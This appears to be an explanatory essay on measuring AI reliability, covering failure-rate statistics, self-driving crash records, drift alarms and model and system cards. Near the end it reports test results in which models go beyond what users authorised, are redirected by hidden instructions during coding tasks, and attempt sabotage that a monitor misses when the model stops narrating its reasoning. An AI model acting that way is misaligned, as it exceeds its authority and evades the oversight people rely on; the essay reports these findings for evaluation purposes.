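Adding more models cannot bring this below v. The calculated range in the table assumes that v is 0.1%. If v is 5%, the range rises to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone.

In the experiment, the vote failed only once, because of its fallback rule. One of the Gemini calls had failed, so the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement. The calculation did not include this rule. Developers should test what happens when a model is unavailable as carefully as they test the models.

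The experiment provides little evidence about common-cause failure. Gemini and Qwen never failed together on substances with several hazard statements, although about three joint failures would be expected if their failures were independent. But all of Gemini's failures were on one of these seven substances, and all of Qwen's were on three others. Even if the substances each model fails on are unrelated, there is a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap. The three models also read the same saved pages, so the test left out errors from earlier steps, such as opening the wrong page, that would affect all of them.

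Nine substances are also too few for a precise estimate. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range widened to between 0.4% and 34% for GPT-5-mini and to between 5% and 41% for the vote, so we can't tell from these data which is more reliable. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior, not chance variation in which substances were tested. For a random sample of nine substances without a failure, the ordinary 95% upper bound would be 28%.

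### A backup simple enough to be free of faults

The failure rates of two complex programs are hard to combine because some demands are difficult for both. Burns and Littlewood report in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that experiments have firmly rejected the idea that separately written programs fail independently, although using several programs still helped considerably on average. If each of two programs fails on 1 demand in 1,000, an assessor can't conclude that both fail together on only 1 demand in a million.

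*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this problem for one kind of pair of channels. Channel A is complex, and testers estimate its failure probability, p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults, and p_B is the probability that it has at least one. Either channel can make the system safe. At Sizewell B, for example, the reactor's shutdown software has about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up.

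The argument runs as follows:

1. The system can fail only if A fails on a demand and B has a fault.
2. To be cautious, assume that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B has a fault is the same on every demand. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one particular demand gives no information about it.
4. The system's failure probability is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a doubt about one may extend to the other. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood what the system had to do, B may have the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such shared causes:

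P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C would not change.

No simple program can find bleeds on a CT scan, so the hospital can't back up the model's diagnosis this way, but it could add a timer that alerts a radiologist when any scan has waited 30 minutes. Suppose every patient whose bleed the model misses would otherwise wait too long, and there is a 1% chance that the timer has a fault. If someone always responds to the alert, the probability that a patient with a bleed waits too long is at most 2.7% × 1% = 0.027%, plus C for shared causes such as a network failure. This figure is an average over the hospital's uncertainty about the timer. If the timer works,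 it prevents all these delays, but if it has a fault, up to 2.7% of patients with bleeds could wait too long.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes similar monitors that guard AI components, and compares them to the protection systems of nuclear plants and the limits that trading venues put on extreme price movements. These monitors work best when someone can state exactly what is unsafe. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that many AI systems have only examples of correct behaviour, so the monitor has to predict from those examples whether an input is safe. It can't just reject every input, which would be completely safe but useless. Such a monitor makes errors of its own, and it would be hard to claim that it is free of faults.

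A monitor can also cause an accident by acting when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The rolls were real, and the pilots' main displays went blank as they tried to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a high roll rate was a poor sign of faulty data. Before adding a monitor, engineers therefore have to estimate how often it will act unnecessarily and how much harm that could do.

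### Measuring the combination directly

Calculating a system's failure rate from those of its components depends on assumptions about how people and software affect each other, but a trial of the whole system measures the result directly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

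The net effect of this change would have been hard to calculate in advance. Removing the second reader from most mammograms could increase the number of missed cancers, while the software's help could reduce it. Radiologists might also read more or less carefully once they see the software's assessment.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
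| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI support (95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the whole interval was below that limit. The result does not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

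The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding about 80 more cancers at screening, not from having 11 fewer interval cancers. Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might have caused no symptoms for years, so the interval cancer rate is the better measure of dangerous misses.

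A trial like this tests one version of the software with one group of radiologists and one way of dividing the work. It also needs many participants, since only about 175 interval cancers occurred among more than 100,000 women. For much rarer failures, engineers still have to calculate the system's failure rate from its components, but they can check the assumptions behind the calculation on more common events.

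The hospital can fairly quickly check its assumption that the model and the radiologist miss bleeds independently. The follow-up records it collects to correct its labels would also show bleeds that both missed. Among 1,100 bleeds, or about a year's worth, the hospital should find one or two such cases if the misses are independent, and about seven if a fifth of the bleeds the model misses are also hard for the radiologist. If the misses were independent, the chance of finding seven or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

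## Learning failure rates from use in the field

Once a model is in use, every new demand adds evidence about how often it fails under real conditions. Field records are messier than test results, though. The amount of use changes from month to month, developers update the model while the data accumulate, and some failures never come to light. The number of failures on record therefore depends on three things:

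recorded failures ≈ exposure × failure rate × share of failures that someone records

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of reported failures depends on how often the product fails, how much people use it, and what share of failures is reported. Suppose reports of failures in an AI product double within a year. If people used the product three times as much and reported the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by a third. If use stayed the same and newspapers covered twice as large a share of the failures, the failure rate did not change.

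### Failure counts that vary with use

Suppose the hospital pools its records with neighbouring hospitals that run the same model. Together they confirm 200 bleeds a month, 40% of them on portable scans. At a miss rate of 2.7%, they should expect 5.4 misses a month. In a month with 250 bleeds, they should expect 6.75, even though the model is no worse.

A Poisson model with an exposure offset makes this adjustment. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a known average rate. If N_t is the number of failures in month t and x_t is the exposure, the model is

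N_t ~ Poisson( x_t × exp(α + βt) )

Here exp(α) is the failure rate at the start and β is the monthly change in its logarithm, so a β of −0.07 means the rate falls by about 7% a month. The logarithm of the expected count is log x_t + α + βt, where the term log x_t is the offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of failures.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. Field counts often vary more than that, which is called *overdispersion*, because failures cluster. A fleet of cars may spend one month on difficult streets, or a faulty update may cause many failures within a few days. To measure overdispersion, analysts compare each month's count with its expected value, E_t:

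φ = [ Σ (N_t − E_t)² / E_t ] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters)

A φ near 1 fits the Poisson assumption. If φ is well above 1, the ordinary standard errors are too small, and the quasi-Poisson correction multiplies them by √φ.

### Did the self-driving cars improve?

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every *disengagement*, an exit from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues fitted this model to their Californian data, which contain 479 disengagements from four companies over two years, using monthly mileage as the exposure. The last column of the table gives 95% intervals calculated from their corrected standard errors.

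| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | φ | 95% interval for the monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's failure rate appeared to fall by 2.1% a month, or nearly 40% over two years, but the data are easily consistent with no improvement. The ordinary Poisson standard error for the slope is 0.011, which gives an interval from −4.2% to +0.1% a month, just short of statistical significance. However, Waymo's monthly counts had twice the variance of a Poisson distribution, and correcting for this raises the standard error to 0.016. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's programme should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise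 and Pony AI still show an improvement after the correction. Zoox's rate looks flat, but its trend is hard to estimate because its cars drove fewer than 100,000 miles.

An earlier study of the same events was more optimistic about Waymo. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled each of the 482 cars separately. In a recurrent-event model, the same car can fail many times, and the chance of a failure on day t depends on how far the car drove that day:

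λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) × x_i(t)

Here x_i(t) is the mileage of car i, and λ₀(t) is the failure rate per thousand miles, which all of a company's cars share. In a reliability growth model, λ₀ can fall over time, as in the Musa-Okumoto model:

λ₀(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

The rate starts at θ₂ and falls faster when θ₁ is larger. If θ₁ is zero, the rate is constant, as Hong and colleagues found for Zoox. For Waymo and Cruise, they preferred the Gompertz curve, in which the rate can rise before it falls. The fitted rates dropped from near 0.1 to around 0.05 events per thousand miles for Waymo, and from 0.2 to around 0.05 for Cruise.

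The two studies give similar estimates of Waymo's improvement but differ on whether chance could explain it. Hong and colleagues compared growth curves but did not report testing Waymo's curve against a constant rate. Their model assumes Poisson variation. They found no sign that some of a company's cars failed more often than others, so the extra variation in Waymo's monthly counts probably came from something that affected the whole fleet, such as a change of routes or a software release.

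The data also weaken the case for Pony AI. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so its disengagement rate before the steep fall is uncertain.

For AI models, comparing failure rates before and after an update is often more useful than fitting a smooth growth curve. Pan and colleagues suggest treating each retraining or tightened control as a repair and checking whether the failure rate changed. Suppose the group of hospitals records 27 misses among 1,000 bleeds before an update and 14 among the next 1,000. If the update had made no difference, each of the 41 misses would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of 14 or fewer in the second would be 3%. Ten months of data are therefore barely enough to show that an update halved the miss rate. The comparison also requires a similar mix of scans in both periods.

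### Why a disengagement is a poor stand-in for a crash

Crashes are rare, and it is often hard to determine who caused one, so researchers turned to disengagements. But a disengagement depends on the test driver as well as the car. Suppose two identical cars each get into ten dangerous situations. One driver takes over in all ten and 40 more times as a precaution, while the other takes over in only five. The first car has ten times as many disengagements, even though its driver is safer. A company could also lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to wait longer or by choosing easier streets.

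Pan and colleagues add that disengagement counts leave out dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over, and they warn against pooling disengagements with collisions. A driverless car has no test driver to take over, so its safety record has to be based on crashes.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Waymo publishes the largest such record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts, with the human rate treated as known.

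| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Chance can't explain these differences, so the main doubts concern the human benchmark. To build it, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal because the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Measured against the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would shrink from 90% to 66%.

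A fleet's record also counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. This rate is higher than the rate of crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

Waymo raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage in those categories. But it counts an injury as serious only if it gets a police report in time to confirm it. If three more cases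 proved serious, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would still be 90%.

The benchmark of an average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and a stricter benchmark would leave them out. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that left older cars out of one of its benchmarks. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

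Waymo's own staff produced its comparison, although an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles passed peer review and appeared as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, made an independent estimate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers read the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

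That is a reduction of 68%, with an interval of about 60% to 76% from chance variation in the 64 crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. It also depends on judging which crashes people would report, and IIHS kept 22% of the reported crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model for a similar judgement and kept 27%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61%.

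Jang also describes ways to misread the federal data. Companies record driverless operation differently, so an analyst who selects crashes by Waymo's code gets 455 from Waymo and one from all the other companies combined. Towing is a bad measure of severity, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even when it has little damage. In about half of the driverless crashes, the car was empty, so nobody inside it could be injured. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. They can't explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, though, since airbags deploy in empty cars too and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

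Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end crashes. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied across companies, another driver had usually hit the automated car. Automated cars therefore failed less often than they crashed, unless the way they braked provoked some of the crashes, and the data showed no clear sign that it did.

The record also leaves out freeways, and it pools many software versions, so it does not give the current version's failure rate. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths. Yarin and Anand (2026), in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, object that a ride can also go badly wrong for a passenger without a collision. IIHS complains that most of Waymo's competitors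 must report their crashes but not their miles, so no one can calculate their crash rates.

### Detecting drift without labels

A failure rate measured in the field can become outdated as quickly as one measured in a test. *Drift* occurs when the inputs or their relation to the correct outputs changes after testing. Changes in the inputs are easier to notice because detecting them doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

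A statistical test on thousands of scans can detect changes that hardly matter. Suppose the group of hospitals takes 4,000 head scans a month to find its 200 bleeds, and 40% of all scans come from portable scanners. One month's share has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so a test would quickly detect a rise to 43%. But if bleeds are equally common on both kinds of scan, that rise would increase the expected miss rate only from 2.7% to 2.9%.

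It can also miss important changes. Suppose doctors begin scanning patients earlier, when bleeds are fainter, and the miss rate doubles while the mix of scanners stays the same. If the model wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans, it normally flags about 575 scans a month, and this number varies by about 22 by chance. The doubled miss rate would reduce the monthly number of flagged scans by only five.

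For more detailed checks, Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents its inputs, and counting how often the model abstains or a person overrules it. Faint bleeds might change the embeddings even when the scanner mix stays the same. However, scans from the same week tend to resemble each other, so a test that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms. Finding out whether the model is missing more bleeds still requires labels.

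### Setting an alarm on confirmed misses

With labels, the hospitals can count misses each month and sound an alarm when the count reaches a level they chose in advance. A low level catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. With 5.4 expected misses, the Poisson distribution gives these average times:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Time to catch a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
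| 10 misses in a month | 21 months | 1.6 months |
| 12 | 104 months | 2.5 months |
| 14 | 700 months | 5.0 months |

Testing each month at the usual 5% significance level is roughly equivalent to setting the alarm threshold at 10, which gives a false alarm about every 20 months. With a threshold of 12, false alarms come less than once in eight years, but the alarm takes two and a half months to catch a doubled rate. In that time, the model misses about 14 more bleeds than it would have at the old rate.

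A monthly alarm ignores a run of moderately bad months. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total, S, of the misses above some allowance:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + N_t − 8)

If the CUSUM allows eight misses a month and raises an alarm when S reaches 5, three consecutive months with 10 misses each would trigger it, although none would reach the simple alarm's threshold of 12. The CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 160 months and takes 2.4 months to detect a doubled miss rate, both slightly better than the simple alarm. If the miss rate rises by half instead, the CUSUM takes about 7.3 months to detect the change and the simple alarm takes 8.4.

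An alarm on total misses can be slow to detect a problem in a group with few misses. The hospitals expect 4.8 misses a month on portable scans and 0.6 on fixed ones. If the miss rate on fixed scanners rises fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%, the expected total rises only to 7.8, and the alarm, set at 12 misses a month, takes about ten months to sound. A separate alarm set at four misses a month on fixed scanners would detect the change in about three months, with one false alarm every 25 years.

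These times assume that the misses follow a Poisson distribution with a known mean. If the variance were twice the mean, as in Waymo's disengagement data, the alarm at 12 could sound falsely about once every 20 months. The 2.7% estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on only 100 bleeds imaged with portable scanners. If the true miss rate had been 4% from the start, the alarm would sound about every nine months even without drift. The alarm would still be useful, because the claimed rate would be wrong.

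### Labels that come late or never

The hospitals may not learn of a missed bleed until the patient returns with worse symptoms. If confirmation takes two months, the alarm detects a doubled miss rate after about 4.5 months instead of 2.5, and the number of extra misses rises from 14 to about 24. Recent months also look better than they were, because some of their misses are not yet on record. The hospitals should therefore wait the same length of time after each month before comparing its count.

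Some patients never return, and others go to another hospital. If follow-up reveals only half of the missed bleeds, a doubled miss rate produces about 5.4 confirmed misses a month, the same number the hospitals expected before the rate doubled. The alarm at 12 would then take 104 months on average to sound. The hospitals need to estimate the share of misses they find and lower the alarm level to match.

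A random audit can supply that estimate, but it requires many rereads. The model clears about 3,425 scans a month, of which 5 or 6 contain a bleed. If radiologists reread a random tenth of them, they would find one missed bleed every two months on average. They could find more with importance sampling, which adds extra rereads of the scans the model was least certain about.

Underreporting distorts a trend less than a rate if the share of misses reported stays steady. If follow-up finds half of the misses every month, the count still doubles when the miss rate doubles. But better follow-up also raises the count, which can make the model appear to be getting worse. The hospitals should record changes in how they look for misses, just as they record changes to the software.

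### Incident databases without exposure

Public incident databases have the same problems, but worse. They collect mostly news reports, which favour dramatic events and English-language sources, and they seldom record how much people used the system. Mengesha and colleagues searched one such database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which they estimated to represent two conversations, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between about 10,000 and 110,000. The 2025 estimate is so high because at least one entry covers thousands of cases. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures the change in the failure rate.

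They address this by defining the question narrowly, naming who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates the trends in harm and exposure separately, using surveys or other indirect data where necessary. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they advise giving no answer. This is a sensible way to decide which problems to investigate, but it can't replace a developer's own records, which could link each failure to the version in use and the number of demands.

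### Monitoring duties and the state of practice

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats many AI medical devices as high-risk systems. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyse data on performance after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not specify a method for the analysis, and that authorities have no duty to combine or publish the incident reports. In May 2026, the only AI-specific reporting duties they found outside the EU were in California and, from 2027, New York. Those laws apply to a few developers of the most advanced models and concern catastrophic risks, so they would not cover a missed bleed.

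General medical device law in both the US and the EU also requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but not how often it happens. Staff may also not think of a missed bleed as a device failure if a radiologist missed it on the same scan. A hospital that wants a miss rate will usually have to arrange the count itself, and can ask for the necessary data when it buys the model.

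There is little agreed guidance on monitoring AI systems in use. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues published the findings in March 2026 in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring, agreed baselines, and thresholds for acting on a change. Correct labels were often late, expensive or missing, and drift was hard to detect. Logs were scattered across systems, human reviewers could not keep up as use grew, and companies had little incentive to share incidents.

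The NIST work collects opinions and does not test any monitoring method, so it can't show which of these problems causes the most harm. In the hospital example, several of them can be partly addressed by setting the baseline, the alarm level and the waiting period for labels before the model goes into use. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and the hospitals should also settle that plan before the first alarm.

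## What a model's documentation should say about its reliability

Before the hospitals can set an alarm on missed bleeds, they need to know how many to expect. A hospital that has not measured this itself depends on the developer's documentation. For most models, this is a *model card*, a short document on the model's intended use, test results and limits. Developers of the largest models often publish a longer *system card*, which also covers the software and safeguards around the model. Either document can contain many test scores without giving a hospital enough information to estimate how many bleeds the model will miss there.

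### What the original model card asked for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a model card, a record of one to two pages. It compared these cards to datasheets in the electronics industry, which describe how a component performs under different test conditions. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats.

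The section on factors already covers much of what a reliability claim needs. In it, the developer lists the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that could change the model's performance, and says which of these were tested. CT scanners count as instruments, so a card for the hospital's model should give separate results for fixed and portable scanners. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for groups defined by more than one factor, such as older men, and considered confidence intervals especially important once a developer divides the results in this way.

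"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card gives four error rates by age and gender. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. Each rate has a 95% interval from the bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the test results and recalculates the rate each time. The bootstrap is a poor choice for rare failures. If a test contains no failures, neither does any sample drawn from it, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

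The proposed card does not include the share of actual use that falls under each condition, or whether the tests were independent. Each release would get a new card, because results can change between versions. In a second example, the first version of a classifier for abusive comments did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did much better. But results can also go out of date while the model stays the same, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners.

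In 2019, Saria and Subbaswamy suggested adding reliability criteria to model cards. Developers would list the changes of setting they had considered, along with any certificates of robustness and results of formal verification. A certificate puts an upper limit on a model's loss when someone alters its inputs slightly, and verification gives yes-or-no answers about particular inputs and outputs. Both are useful, but neither gives the model's failure rate in actual use. Saria and Subbaswamy left open which items should be compulsory and who should set and enforce the requirements. Enforcement matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues conceded, a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty.

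### What audits of published cards found

Many models have little or no documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. A third had no model card, and the median card was about 238 words long. Developers often make new models by adapting existing ones, and the adapted models tend to have shorter cards that rely more on templates. Short cards are a particular problem for these models because adaptation can change how a model fails, and the original test results may no longer apply.

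Model cards seldom discuss risks, and most of those that do have copied the text. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *RiskRAG* that 14% of the 450,000 cards in a July 2024 snapshot mentioned risks. Of these, 96% repeated text from a set of 2,672 cards, so only about 0.6% of all cards contributed original text on risk. The average card is a poor guide to the models a hospital might use, though, because many public models are small experiments. An earlier study of 32,000 cards found sections on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards but in 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models.

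*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards in more detail. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% named uses for which the model was unsuitable. The study then used three language models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Some leading laboratories reached about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The scores reward detailed coverage of each topic, but the list of topics leaves out the number of tests and the uncertainty of the results, so a developer could get full marks without publishing any failure rate that a hospital could use.

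*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), a smaller study that is closer to the hospital's needs, compared ten model cards with 43 requirements from AI ethics guidelines. All ten explained their evaluation data and results. Descriptions of what makes accuracy rise or fall were scarce, and none explained how the developer would keep checking accuracy after release. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, so a random sample would probably do worse.

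Another audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), looks at individual test results instead of whole cards. It collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, testing software and other public sources. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 94% lacked the temperature. For tests of agents, every record lacked the evaluation plan and its limits. Where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 17% of the basic settings on average and the developers' records contained none.

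Readers can rarely check one source against another, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the audit. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 52% of these their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, so chance may explain some of the disagreements. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, but this partly reflects what they managed to collect, since they had matching documentation records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

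### Hazard logs without failure rates

Later proposals add more about what can go wrong. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, describes a "hazard-aware" system card that developers update throughout the system's life. The card lists known hazards, the safeguards against each one, and the problems that each version fixes. Each hazard gets an identifier, much as software vulnerabilities do.

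In their example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer records the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, makes a safety filter more sensitive, adds an instruction to the chatbot's prompt, and publishes version 1.3 of the card. A clinic that reads the new card learns that the fault existed and which version addresses it, but not how often the chatbot gave such advice before the repair or how often it still does.

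The framework defines a "hazard probability score" as the probability that the hazard occurs given an input. Sidhpurwala and colleagues do not explain how to estimate it, how many tests it needs or how to report its uncertainty. The definition also leaves out how often users provide the input. Suppose the chatbot gave bad advice on 30% of celebrity questions before the repair and 3% afterwards, and one conversation in 10,000 includes such a question. The failure rate per conversation would have fallen from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in a million. A clinic whose patients ask about celebrities ten times as often would have ten times the failure rate per conversation, so it needs both the failure rate on these questions and how often they come up.

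Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card from the 2,672 original texts and 649 reports of AI incidents. In a test with 50 developers, 74% preferred its reports to an ordinary card. The drafts can remind developers of risks they had overlooked, but the tool has a similar gap because incident reports can't supply a failure rate without a record of how much the systems were used.

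### Failure figures from leading laboratories

The largest laboratories publish far more than the typical developer. Their system cards contain many failure rates, but a failure rate is hard to use without the number of tests and the conditions under which the laboratory ran them.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what the user authorised. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Even 20 independent runs per model would be convincing evidence of improvement, because a model that fails 48% of the time would almost never pass 20 in a row. GPT-6 Astra's remaining failure rate is much less certain, since the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no runs fail is 14% after 20 runs and 0.3% after 1,000.

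Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution of this kind in the change log: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same update clarifies which tests the company built after training the model. This helps readers judge the results, since a model may pass a test only because it trained on similar cases.

Laboratories also summarise their results as comparisons with earlier models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cybersecurity tests. Such comparisons help a customer choose between versions, but they don't show whether either version is reliable enough for a particular use. Halving a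 failure rate could mean going from 20% to 10% or from 0.02% to 0.01%, and a hospital might accept a model that fails 0.01% of the time but reject one that fails 10% of the time.

Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarised Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the blog, attackers who hid instructions in material the model read during coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate of a single attempt, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes all 200 has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If the successes instead came from a few scenarios, the model was safe in most scenarios but failed far more often than 0.41% of the time in those few. Readers need the results by scenario to know which is the case.

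Test conditions can matter just as much. Digital Applied reports that in a sabotage test on the same card, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught every attempt, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped narrating. To use either figure, a customer needs to know which condition applies to their own system.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that laboratories often compress their evidence into labels and scorecards. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium because persuasion, the highest-scoring category, was medium. OpenAI was more careful in its card for o1. It treated test results as a lower bound on risk, because better prompting could bring out more capability, and warned that the released model might perform differently from the near-final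 version tested. Meta's report on Muse Spark includes confidence intervals and a change log, and it separates the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. A hospital similarly needs the model's misses reported separately from the misses that the radiologist fails to correct.

### A reliability entry for the CT model

A developer could add the missing information to a model card as a single table. The following entry for the hospital's CT model uses the estimates for fixed and portable scanners from the earlier test. The other details are invented.

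| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure definition | The model does not flag a bleed. Two radiologists decided which scans showed one; no follow-up check of their decisions yet. |
| Operating envelope | Adults, on the fixed and portable scanner models that the card names |
| Operational profile | 60% of bleeds on fixed scanners, 40% on portable ones |
| Results on fixed scanners | 5 misses in 1,000 bleeds: 0.5% (95% interval 0.2% to 1.2%) |
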